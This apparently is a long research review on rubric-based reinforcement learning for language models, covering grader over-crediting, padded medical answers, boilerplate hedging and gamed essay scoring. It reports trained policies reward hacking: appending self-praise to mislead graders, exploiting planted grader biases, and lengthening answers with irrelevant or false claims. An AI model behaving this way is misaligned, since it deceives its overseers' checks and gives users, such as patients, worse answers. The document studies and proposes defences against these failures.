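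The generated checks required things that were mostly reasonable to want in a report, but that the task hadn't asked for. One, for example, required a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Requiring reports to pass every check made this problem much worse. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 percent of correct reports, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60 percent of correct reports pass all ten. With another set of generated checks, allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports accepted from 5.6 to 69.4 percent.

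A weighted sum is more forgiving than an all-or-nothing test, because a correct report that misses one of twelve equally weighted checks still scores 0.92. But if the missed check asks for a recommendation that nobody requested, the policy could learn in training to add one to gain the remaining 0.08. Unnecessary criteria, which would make an all-or-nothing test too strict, would therefore make a policy trained on a sum too wordy.

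Format did matter in another of the paper's experiments, which used answers and summaries that people had checked for unsupported claims. The grader accepted only 41.2 percent of the answers that people considered faithful to their sources when it was given ten general checks as a list, and 75.0 percent when it was given the same checks as a paragraph. One check prohibited any inference beyond what the source directly supported, but answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the human annotators had allowed. A grader using the paragraph could treat a borderline inference as minor, while one failed check on the list was enough to reject the answer.

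An overall judgment without criteria has the opposite weakness. When the researchers asked the main grader only for a verdict on the security reports, it accepted every correct report, but also every report that had missed one of the two main problems. They had not instructed it to check for omissions.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a finding that also concerns omissions as evidence against breaking judgments into parts. They report that graders using a detailed rubric as a whole do better than item-by-item graders on tasks where completeness matters. The source is evidently Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, but the item-by-item graders that did worse in that paper had split the answer into separate claims, not the rubric into separate criteria. They compared each claim with a reference answer, and an answer can pass that test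 while leaving out half of what it should contain.

Zhang also tried splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one, which is much closer to how a rubric works. On a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, this method was right 87 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the grader, compared with 70 to 85 percent for reading the answer as a whole and 55 to 78 percent for splitting the answer instead. Checking required items one at a time therefore worked best for judging completeness, but the grader had to read and write about 28 percent more text.

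The test favored this method because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by removing half of the items from the correct ones. Splitting the answer had originally done worse than reading it whole, but it did slightly better on 60 answers that one person labeled by a looser standard. All of these questions were factual, so the reference determined what a complete answer included. A eulogy has no such reference, and one that covered everything worth saying about the bus driver would be far too long.

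## Credit for criteria the answer did not meet

A grader can misapply a sound criterion. It over-credits an answer when it marks a criterion as met that stronger graders mark as unmet. In an evaluation, the error only makes one score slightly too high, but in training it makes similar answers more common, so the grader over-credits more of them.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as a request for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with a particular heading style for each. Early in their experiments, the model began adding remarks like "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" These remarks were no use to the reader but misled the grader into giving a high reward.

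Anyone who reads a few answers will notice self-praise. Most over-crediting is harder to see, because the answer comes close to meeting the criterion.

### Checking the grader against a panel

Mahmoud measured over-crediting in medicine and science by having stronger models check the training grader's verdicts. Mahmoud trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one policy received its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, the cheap grader that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and another from GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used as rewards.

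Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors gave answers too much credit. On the untrained policy's answers to scientific questions, 19.8 percent of its verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority withheld, and only 4.4 percent did the reverse.

To see what training does with such errors, Mahmoud looked at the criteria that the policy had just started to get credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

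exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts. N is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't 25 training steps earlier, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and w is the criterion's weight. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40 percent. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member disagrees.

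| Field and grader | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was undeserved in both fields. Larger medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no better. Their rate of undeserved credit also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

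The rate could be high, and even rise, without the policy learning to exploit anything. A grader that is inconsistent on a borderline criterion may credit it at one check, reject it at the next and credit it again later, and each time the credit returns, it counts as new. As real improvements run out, these flips make up a larger share of new credit. But random flips lower the reward as often as they raise it, so they can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's average reward kept rising. Over the same period, the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

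The results are similar on HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 percent by step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. Mahmoud trained each policy only once, so some of the difference could be luck, but its direction is the same in the panel and HealthBench results.

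The panel is less clearly right when it disagrees with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Medical and scientific experts had judged answers by older GPT-4 models on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a 100-point measure of agreement with these experts that weights passes and failures equally, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields. Since the grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved, though only if all three panel models made the same mistake.

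GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science on the same measure, only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B, but it gave about seven times as much incorrect credit in training. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is apparently a poor guide to how much incorrect credit it will give in training, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the grader mistakenly rewards.

### Three kinds of near miss

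Mahmoud sorted 53,447 cases of incorrect credit into three types. To illustrate them, suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee.

In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require the answer to advise against ibuprofen and suggest acetaminophen instead, and the grader might give full credit to an answer that only advises against ibuprofen.

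In 35 percent of these cases, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state and gave credit for it. Another criterion requires a warning that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. The answer only tells the patient to watch for black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut, but the grader infers the warning and marks the criterion as met. A patient might not make that inference, although a doctor would.

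In the remaining 29 percent, the grader matched the criterion too loosely. A third criterion requires the answer to recommend a test of how quickly the blood clots. The grader accepts "regular checkups with your doctor", which is on the right topic but does not mention the test.

The grading instructions already covered the first type, since the grader was supposed to fail an answer that missed any part of a criterion, except where the criterion merely listed examples. It might be more reliable to split such criteria when writing the rubric, so that advising against ibuprofen and suggesting acetaminophen earn credit separately. Splitting wouldn't help with the other two types, where the grader has to decide how close an answer must come to earn credit.

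The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders and both fields. Mahmoud suggests that the failures reflect general limits of using language models to check rubrics. The classification method may have added to the uniformity, because GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel, described every failure, and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions.

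Graders may also credit near misses on some criteria for a eulogy. If the rubric for the bus driver's eulogy required the speech to name his route and say how long he drove it, a grader might give credit for a speech that included only one of these, and anyone could confirm the error. But if the criterion is that the anecdote be moving, three models that reject the grader's verdict may only differ from the grader on what counts as moving, so the exploitation rate would measure disagreement as well as error.

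### A signal for when to stop

Consulting three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud also proposes a measure that needs no grader. It relies on a policy writing far better answers when it can read the rubric. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when the rubric was in its instructions. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38.

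The policy first writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The program then calculates how probable each answer is for the same policy with and without the rubric, and averages the difference:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

Here y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and each logarithm is averaged per token (a word or part of a word). Mahmoud calls Δ the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative, because the answers are less probable for a policy that can't see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

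With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini, it narrowed for a while, then stalled or widened again. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward was not a useful sign of that peak, because it was highest at or near the last check in every run, including those in which the panel's score had already fallen.

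Stopping at the right time has a modest benefit. In the weak medical run, it would have kept the panel score at about 0.38 instead of 0.36. That prevents some damage but doesn't provide the gains that training with a better grader would have produced. The measure also uses answers written with the rubric as its target. For a eulogy, the gap would close as the policy learned to write to the checklist, whether or not the checklist described a good eulogy.

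### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A real grader has many biases, and nobody can tell exactly when a policy starts to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately added biases. In their setup, called CHERRL, an ordinary grader scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and the answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if a second grader finds a specific irrelevant feature.

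They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction following and on medical conversations from HealthBench, with one of four biases at a time. The biases favored particular words (such as "empower", or an invitation to "feel free" to ask more), a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They defined exploitation as starting when the extra reward and the feature's frequency in high-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

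| Favored feature | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Warm closing | not exploited | step 68 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
| Three-part format | step 301 | not exploited |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. For the first 60 steps, they compared the odds of a feature appearing in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was close to 1 for particular words and warm closings but only 0.53 to 0.57 for self-praise. If good answers often end warmly, training on the rubric alone makes warm endings more common, so the policy receives the bonus early. The pattern comes from six runs and isn't perfect. Particular words had the highest ratio of all in instruction following (1.09), yet the policy exploited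 them later there than in medicine, where the ratio was 0.91.

In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. Medical advice seldom has a fixed three-part structure, so the bonus was rarely given. The bias was still in the reward, and the policy might have learned to exploit it with longer training.

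A smaller bonus delayed discovery but didn't prevent it. The policy began exploiting the "feel free" closing at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. Once the policy had found a feature, its use of that feature usually surged within 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the three-part format 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time.

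The policies that exploited an added bias also did worse at their main task than a policy trained without one. Self-praise did the most harm. In instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 on a separate test, the policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3, and the one that learned to praise itself scored 23.7. The corresponding medical scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1, so in both cases the self-praising policy did worse than the untrained model. The medical policy that praised itself also scored 3.3 on a writing benchmark, compared with 4.1 for the policy trained without the bias, though neither had trained on writing. The added biases earned a bonus worth half the maximum rubric score, which is large, so natural biases may do less damage.

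Wang and colleagues also tried to detect exploitation from training logs. Their detector is a language model that compares answers from different stages of training, identifies a possible shortcut, measures how often it appears and estimates when it took hold. It is given the total reward but not the bonus. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. Monitors that examined each stage separately missed three of the six cases, since an invitation to ask more questions looks harmless until its frequency jumps. The near misses in Mahmoud's experiments would probably be harder to detect this way, because they may not share any phrase or format.

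### Repairing the grader

Using a stronger grader is the most direct fix and has the largest measured effect. In Mahmoud's experiments, grading with GPT-OSS-120B cut incorrect credit to about a seventh and kept the exploitation rate from growing. However, judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers overall.

Developers can also train a model to grade against rubrics. He et al. had people check answers against rubrics and explain their verdicts, then trained a copy of Llama 4 Maverick to match those verdicts. Its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. They report that this grader was harder to game than the original model, but they still added two criteria to every rubric: the answer had to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and its last sentence had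 to be complete.

He et al. used an all-or-nothing reward, so an answer that failed either criterion got zero. They report that adding the criteria fully solved the problem, and that without them the policy tended to go back to self-praise or overlong answers. They give examples but no counts, so it is hard to tell how fully the problem was solved. The first criterion also depends on someone having already noticed the trick.

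The all-or-nothing rule may also have helped, because undeserved credit for one criterion raises the reward only if the answer passes all the others. A policy trained this way fully satisfied the rubric on 58.1 percent of test prompts, compared with 53.6 percent for one rewarded for the share of criteria met. The researchers suspect that partial credit lets more of the grader's errors into the reward. But the test used the same all-or-nothing rule, which favored the policy trained on it.

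To limit grading errors, Yu and colleagues check criteria with code where they can and give the grader only the information it needs. In their work on questions about images, code could check about 61 percent of the criteria in the grader's training data. They withhold the correct values from the language model that extracts values for the code, because it might otherwise copy them and report that the answer contained them. They also withhold the image from the grader, which could otherwise solve the problem itself and credit the policy with the solution.

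To test these precautions, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and measured how often the grader gave them undeserved credit. The adversarial answers used tricks such as evading the question in technical-sounding language or showing algebra that never reached a result.

| | Standard method | Grader also sees the image | No restrictions on what the grader sees | No code checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
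| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Undeserved credit: no final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Undeserved credit: off topic | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Undeserved credit: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Undeserved credit: adversarial | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Limiting what the grader could see reduced undeserved credit by about a quarter for answers that never reached a conclusion and by a fifth for adversarial answers. Code checks reduced it by similar or slightly smaller amounts. Grading accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to use either method.

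Nearly a fifth of the adversarial attempts still succeeded. With the standard method, adversarial answers received undeserved credit more often on criteria that code checked (21.4 percent) than on those that the grader judged (13.7 percent). The code can compare two values reliably, but a language model has to supply one of them, and a confident enough evasion can apparently mislead the model.

Policies trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for the right final answer. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the precautions, because the method also added rubrics and changed how the scores were combined.

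These precautions suit image questions much better than eulogies. Code could check the bus driver's name, his route and the length of the speech. Hiding material from the grader works when a criterion concerns one extractable fact, but a grader judging whether the ending fits the rest of the speech needs to see all of it, including any passages the policy has learned to write to influence the grader.

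## Criteria met by longer and worse answers

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad answer a high reward if the rubric leaves out something that matters. If no criterion penalizes length, error or irrelevance, a policy can raise its score by adding material.

### Why an extra paragraph pays

Suppose the rubric for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen has ten equally weighted presence criteria and nothing else. The policy's answer meets five of them and scores 0.5. Adding a paragraph about the kidneys that has a 30 percent chance of meeting a sixth criterion would raise the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. The extra paragraph can't lower the reward, even if it is irrelevant or false, because it removes nothing the answer already contains and the rubric has no criterion for irrelevant or false content.

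Penalties change the calculation. Let p be the chance that the paragraph meets another criterion of weight w, and q the chance that it commits a fault of weight v. If W is the total of the positive weights, then:

expected change in reward = (p·w − q·v) / W

If an added paragraph has a 0.3 chance (p) of meeting a criterion and a 0.1 chance (q) of committing a fault, it raises the expected score unless the fault weighs more than three times as much as the criterion. Published weights can be far below that ratio. In the bicarbonate rubric, the six positive criteria had an average weight of 3.7 and the one pitfall had a weight of 1. With those weights, a paragraph would raise the expected score even if it were three times as likely to commit the fault as to earn credit.

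A yes-or-no penalty also gets weaker as the answer grows. An answer with one false statement has already failed the criterion "contains no false statements", so a second doesn't lower the score further. If each paragraph independently has a 10 percent chance of containing a false statement, the first paragraph lowers the expected score by 0.1v. The tenth lowers it by only 0.039v, because there is a 61 percent chance that the answer has already lost the credit. Presence criteria don't weaken in this way, since each one adds its own credit until all have been met.

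A policy's answers to the same prompt vary in length by chance. If the longer ones meet more criteria on average, training makes long answers more likely, even without any reasoning by the policy about length.

### The same answers judged without the rubric

Mahmoud looked for this problem in the medical policy trained with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The three leading models from the reference panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent when they did not.

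Both methods picked a winner on 432 of the prompts. On 304 of these, the judges favored the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The reverse happened on only 8. Since the judges using the rubric were at least as capable as the training grader, the trained policy's answers probably did meet more of the criteria.

The judges without the rubric also scored each answer on several qualities from 1 to 7:

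| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained answers were more complete and worse on everything else. Their average length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

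The judges that Mahmoud calls "rubric-free" had something close to a generic rubric, although they could weigh its parts freely in the overall score. Their instructions defined the five specific qualities, two of which (conciseness and relevance) count against padding. The instructions also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Judges with different instructions might have penalized the extra length less.

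The drop in the factual correctness score is harder to interpret because the scale was based on the number of errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer that becomes three times as long without becoming less reliable will have about three times as many errors, and so a lower score. That seems to be roughly what happened. When Mahmoud compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, answers that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria they met (−0.01).

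So the policy may have made more errors only because its answers were longer. Patients are still worse off, because one wrong statement about a drug can do harm however many correct statements surround it.

Using a stronger grader reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even with the strong grader in science, the trained policy's answers won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric.

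No doctors or patients took part in these comparisons, and Mahmoud warns that the judges may share blind spots with the graders. Each policy also comes from a single training run. These limits cast little doubt on the padding, because the drop in conciseness is so large and the growth in length is easy to measure. They leave more doubt about whether the longer answers were worse overall. Some people would presumably accept extra reading for a more complete answer, at least if they could spot the errors.

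### What the criteria asked for

Mahmoud suggests that the policy padded its answers because of what the rubrics rewarded. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what the grader had to check. Presence criteria had 90.2 percent of the total weight, and more than half of that was for stating specific facts, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Absence criteria, such as a ban on incorrect medical statements, had 8.6 percent, and 1.1 percent fit neither category.

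The policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. During training, the share of presence criteria that its answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. With these weights, the gain on presence criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the total score, and the loss on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. The policy could have failed every absence criterion and still scored about 9 points higher than the untrained model.

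Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such relationship for absence criteria.

All of this fits the explanation, but Mahmoud points out that correlations can't establish it. Testing it properly would require training several policies on rubrics that differed only in the weight of their absence criteria, which nobody did here.

HealthBench might be a partial test because its clinicians gave more weight to absence criteria, though these still make up only 22.5 percent of the total, against 76.1 percent for presence criteria. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points and its conciseness by 1.38. Mahmoud describes these smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics.

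The balance could help explain why verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted less often on HealthBench. However, the policy had never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these scores didn't see them, so the balance can't explain why the answers deteriorated less. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts lengthened less, becoming 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times for the other medical prompts.

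### A run in which answers got shorter

Answers can get shorter during training on rubric rewards, as they did in a small run that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Autorubric*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 321 of the instruction-following prompts from *AdvancedIF*, each with about seven criteria written by experts, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 training steps, while the average length fell 33 percent, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

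The improvement in score is less certain than the reduction in length. The researchers checked ten stages of training and reported the one with the highest score, so some improvement was likely by luck alone. When they generated new answers and had another model grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance on 81 prompts.

The average answer on the training prompts grew from 782 tokens in the third of five passes through the data to 1,452 in the last. But the test score fell to 0.629 over the same period, so the grader wasn't rewarding the extra length. The score may have fallen because training had become unstable.

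These criteria, unlike those in the medical run, check instructions stated in the prompt. In the medical run, the policy can't see which of many relevant facts are on the list, so a longer answer lets it make more guesses. A prompt that asks for five to eight hikes in order of duration leaves much less to guess.

Instructions also often set an upper limit. If a prompt asks for five to eight hikes, listing a ninth breaks the request, so a criterion that seems to check only for presence can also penalize excess. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the biggest gains were on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria for content and facts remained unmet.

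There was also less to gain by adding material, because the untrained model already earned about three quarters of the available credit, compared with 29 percent for the untrained medical model. Its answers also started out perhaps twice as long on average as the medical model's, so it had more to cut. The two experiments used different models and graders, and the medical run was much longer, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

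The grader was probably not just biased against long answers. In a separate test on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified only 2 of 14 answers labeled too verbose and rated 11 of the other 12 as the right length. It identified 14 of 20 answers labeled too brief. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the grader treats real answers.

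The run shows that rubric training can avoid padding when the criteria include limits and the policy is given the criteria. A family asking for a eulogy may set a few limits, such as a three-minute length and no fuss, but their request won't state most of what would make the speech good. Training a policy on a hidden list of what the speech should contain would therefore be closer to the medical case.

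### Writing for a scoring program

People exploited automatic essay scoring long before anyone trained a language model on rubrics. E-rater, a program from the American testing company ETS, scores essays by adding up weighted measurements. Its vocabulary measure rises with the length and rarity of the words, and its development measure depends on the number and length of the paragraphs. ETS fitted the weights to human readers' scores, and the program's scores were usually quite close to theirs on ordinary essays.

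Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, looked for ways the essay-scoring program could fail if it were the only scorer. Writing experts tried to write essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. They succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to score too high but only 10 of 24 attempts to score too low, according to Wendler and Bridgeman's (2014) summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. This may be because the features the program counts are easy to add, while a good essay usually contains many of them anyway.

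Two of the most effective tricks were repeating a set of paragraphs several times and repeating one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a similar test, in which a student's mother gave an essay-scoring program the opening of a Stephen King story. It earned a 3, and the same paragraphs pasted in twice earned a 4.

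Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, went further and used meaningless text. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that he and three students built in 2014. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay included the words "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". He made longer essays by combining paragraphs from two that the program had generated from the same keywords.

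Perelman submitted 38 nonsense essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. All of them scored at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Perelman also cites a report that several early scoring programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

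Any current language model can identify the essays as nonsense, so this trick wouldn't work well against a rubric reward. E-rater counted words and paragraphs correctly, as it was designed to, but its score didn't account for whether an essay meant anything. Rubrics for medical answers omit far less, but the trained policy still exploited what they left out.

Unlike the medical experiments, these results are about writing. But they concern argumentative essays by people and don't establish how a policy trained on a modern writing rubric would behave. Perelman, a long-standing critic of automatic scoring, designed his generator around e-rater's known measurements, so his results show what the program could be made to accept, not how often students fooled it. There is some indirect evidence that coaching had an effect. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation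 higher than human raters did, and ETS researchers thought one possible reason was coaching schools that taught students to memorize long passages.

ETS responded by adding checks. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, later versions of e-rater flag essays with repeated paragraphs and send them to human raters. In 2018, ETS researchers also published a detector for essays from Perelman's generator. Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, since no student could run his generator in an exam. Students could still learn to write at great length and memorize rare words, which the detector almost certainly wouldn't catch. He also argued that the scoring itself hadn't changed enough, because the new version still gave many of the flagged essays a 4 or a 5.

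### Why faults are harder to list than contents

The natural remedy for padding is to write more absence criteria and give them more weight. Mahmoud proposes this as a next step but doesn't test it. It would probably help, since most faults barely lowered the score under the existing weights. But it is hard to write absence criteria that cover enough faults and that a grader can check.

A good answer about warfarin has a limited number of important facts, which the rubric's writer can copy from a reference answer. The reference answer doesn't show which false or irrelevant statements other answers might contain, and there is no limit to those. Which ones appear depends on the policy and may change as it learns. Gunjal and colleagues suspected that this was why removing their pitfall criteria made no difference to the policy's score.

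A developer can avoid the listing problem with a general criterion, such as "contains no false statements" or "contains nothing unnecessary", but this is much harder to check than a stated dose. To confirm that nothing in an answer is false, the grader has to know whether every statement is true, including ones that nobody expected.

The share of correctness criteria in Mahmoud's rubrics that answers met rose slightly during training, from 36.2 to 39.1 percent, even though the judges without the rubric gave lower scores for factual correctness. One possible explanation is that most of the untrained model's answers had already failed these criteria, so further errors did not lower the score. Deducting points for each error would penalize them, but the grader would have to find them all.

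Rao and Callison-Burch also ran an experiment in which the rubric did cover the relevant faults. They had a small language model write reviews of ten scientific papers and scored these on ten criteria, including one for conciseness and a penalty for misrepresenting the paper. They then had another model rewrite the small model's one-line instructions to address the criteria it had failed, without training the small model itself. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but the share of reviews that met the conciseness criterion fell from 100 to 50 percent, and 40 to 60 percent of reviews still contained invented details. Gains on other criteria more than offset both faults in the average score. Reviews written with an expert's instructions scored 0.82 and were all concise.

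Heavier penalties for errors would discourage padding, but they would also discourage useful material. Suppose one paragraph in ten contains an error, and an error loses five times as many points as meeting a presence criterion gains. Adding a paragraph then raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of meeting a new criterion. Many paragraphs that a patient would want to read would fall short of that. With extreme penalties, the safest answer would say almost nothing.

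A length limit avoids some of these problems because code can check it, but it doesn't control what goes into the answer. Goel and colleagues limited their research plans to 750 words, and the experts still found them unnecessarily complicated.

A few faults in a eulogy are easy to specify, such as getting the driver's name wrong, running past three minutes or making a fuss of him. Most others, like a second anecdote that weakens the first, take taste to recognize. Banning particular phrases is easier but doesn't achieve much, because a policy barred from closing with the assurance that he is still driving somewhere could end with any other stock consolation not on the list.

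## Hedging and boilerplate from criteria about procedure

Procedural criteria are presence criteria meant to prevent overconfident or one-sided answers. They require an answer to acknowledge uncertainty, recommend consulting a professional, present another view or state its limitations. An answer can usually meet one of these criteria with a single sentence that signals good conduct.

### The habit and the sentence

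A good doctor says when she is unsure, and says plainly that antibiotics don't cure a virus. She is trustworthy because she treats the two cases differently. A yes-or-no check on a single answer can't show whether the writer has that habit, only whether the answer contains a sentence that sounds careful.

The same gap exists in writing. "Critics may see this differently" meets the criterion "acknowledges a counterargument" just as well as a page of serious engagement with the best objection. Likewise, "words cannot express our loss" is enough to meet "acknowledges grief" in the bus driver's rubric.

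Adding the word "appropriate" to a criterion helps a little, because the grader may then consider whether the case warrants doubt. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, scores "Appropriate uncertainty" and "Escalation and referral" as pass-or-fail items, although it scores four of its other criteria on three levels. To judge whether uncertainty is appropriate, the grader has to know how settled the medical question is, and the criterion doesn't provide that information.

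Citations are another sign of good conduct, but they can mislead. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent about 3,600 health questions to Google and studied the AI-written overviews that appeared above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported only 56.7 percent of the statements with citations. An overview's accuracy, graded against physicians' criteria, was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. The study doesn't examine how Google trained the system, so it isn't evidence about rubric rewards, but it suggests that a criterion like "cites a source" would credit many statements that their sources don't support.

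### What a hedge tells the reader

Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. If it hedges every answer, each answer still has an 80 percent chance of being right, so the reader learns nothing from the hedge. If it hedges exactly the 20 wrong answers, the reader knows which ones to distrust.

Information theory puts a number on cases in between. Let W be whether an answer is wrong and G whether it contains a hedge. The information that the hedge carries is the reader's uncertainty about W without it, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing it:

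I = H(W) − H(W | G)

H is entropy, measured in bits. For a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, H(W) is 0.72 bits, so a hedge can provide at most 0.72 bits of information about whether an answer is wrong.

| What the model hedges | Answers that meet "acknowledges uncertainty" | Wrong among hedged answers | Wrong among unhedged answers | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 | 20% | – | 0 bits |
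| A random half | 50 | 20% | 20% | 0 bits |
| 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones | 25 | 60% | 7% | 0.21 bits |
| Only the 20 wrong answers | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |

A criterion that rewards hedging on every question gives more credit to a model that always hedges, which doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt, than to a model that hedges only when its answer is likely to be wrong.

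Some cautions give the reader specific information rather than signal how reliable the answer is. "Safe for most people, but not if you have kidney disease" can help a reader even if the model writes it every time, because the reader may not have known that kidney disease mattered. The calculation applies to general hedges, such as a reminder that individual circumstances vary.

### When always hedging pays

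A rubric can reward hedging on some prompts and penalize it on others. Suppose a share p of prompts reward a hedge by w points, a share q penalize a needless one by v points, and the rest ignore it. If a policy can't tell the prompts apart, hedging every answer changes its average reward by:

pw − qv

So it should always hedge when pw is greater than qv, and never hedge when pw is smaller. Hedging on a random fraction of prompts produces only that fraction of the gain or loss from always hedging, so either always hedging or never hedging is at least as good.

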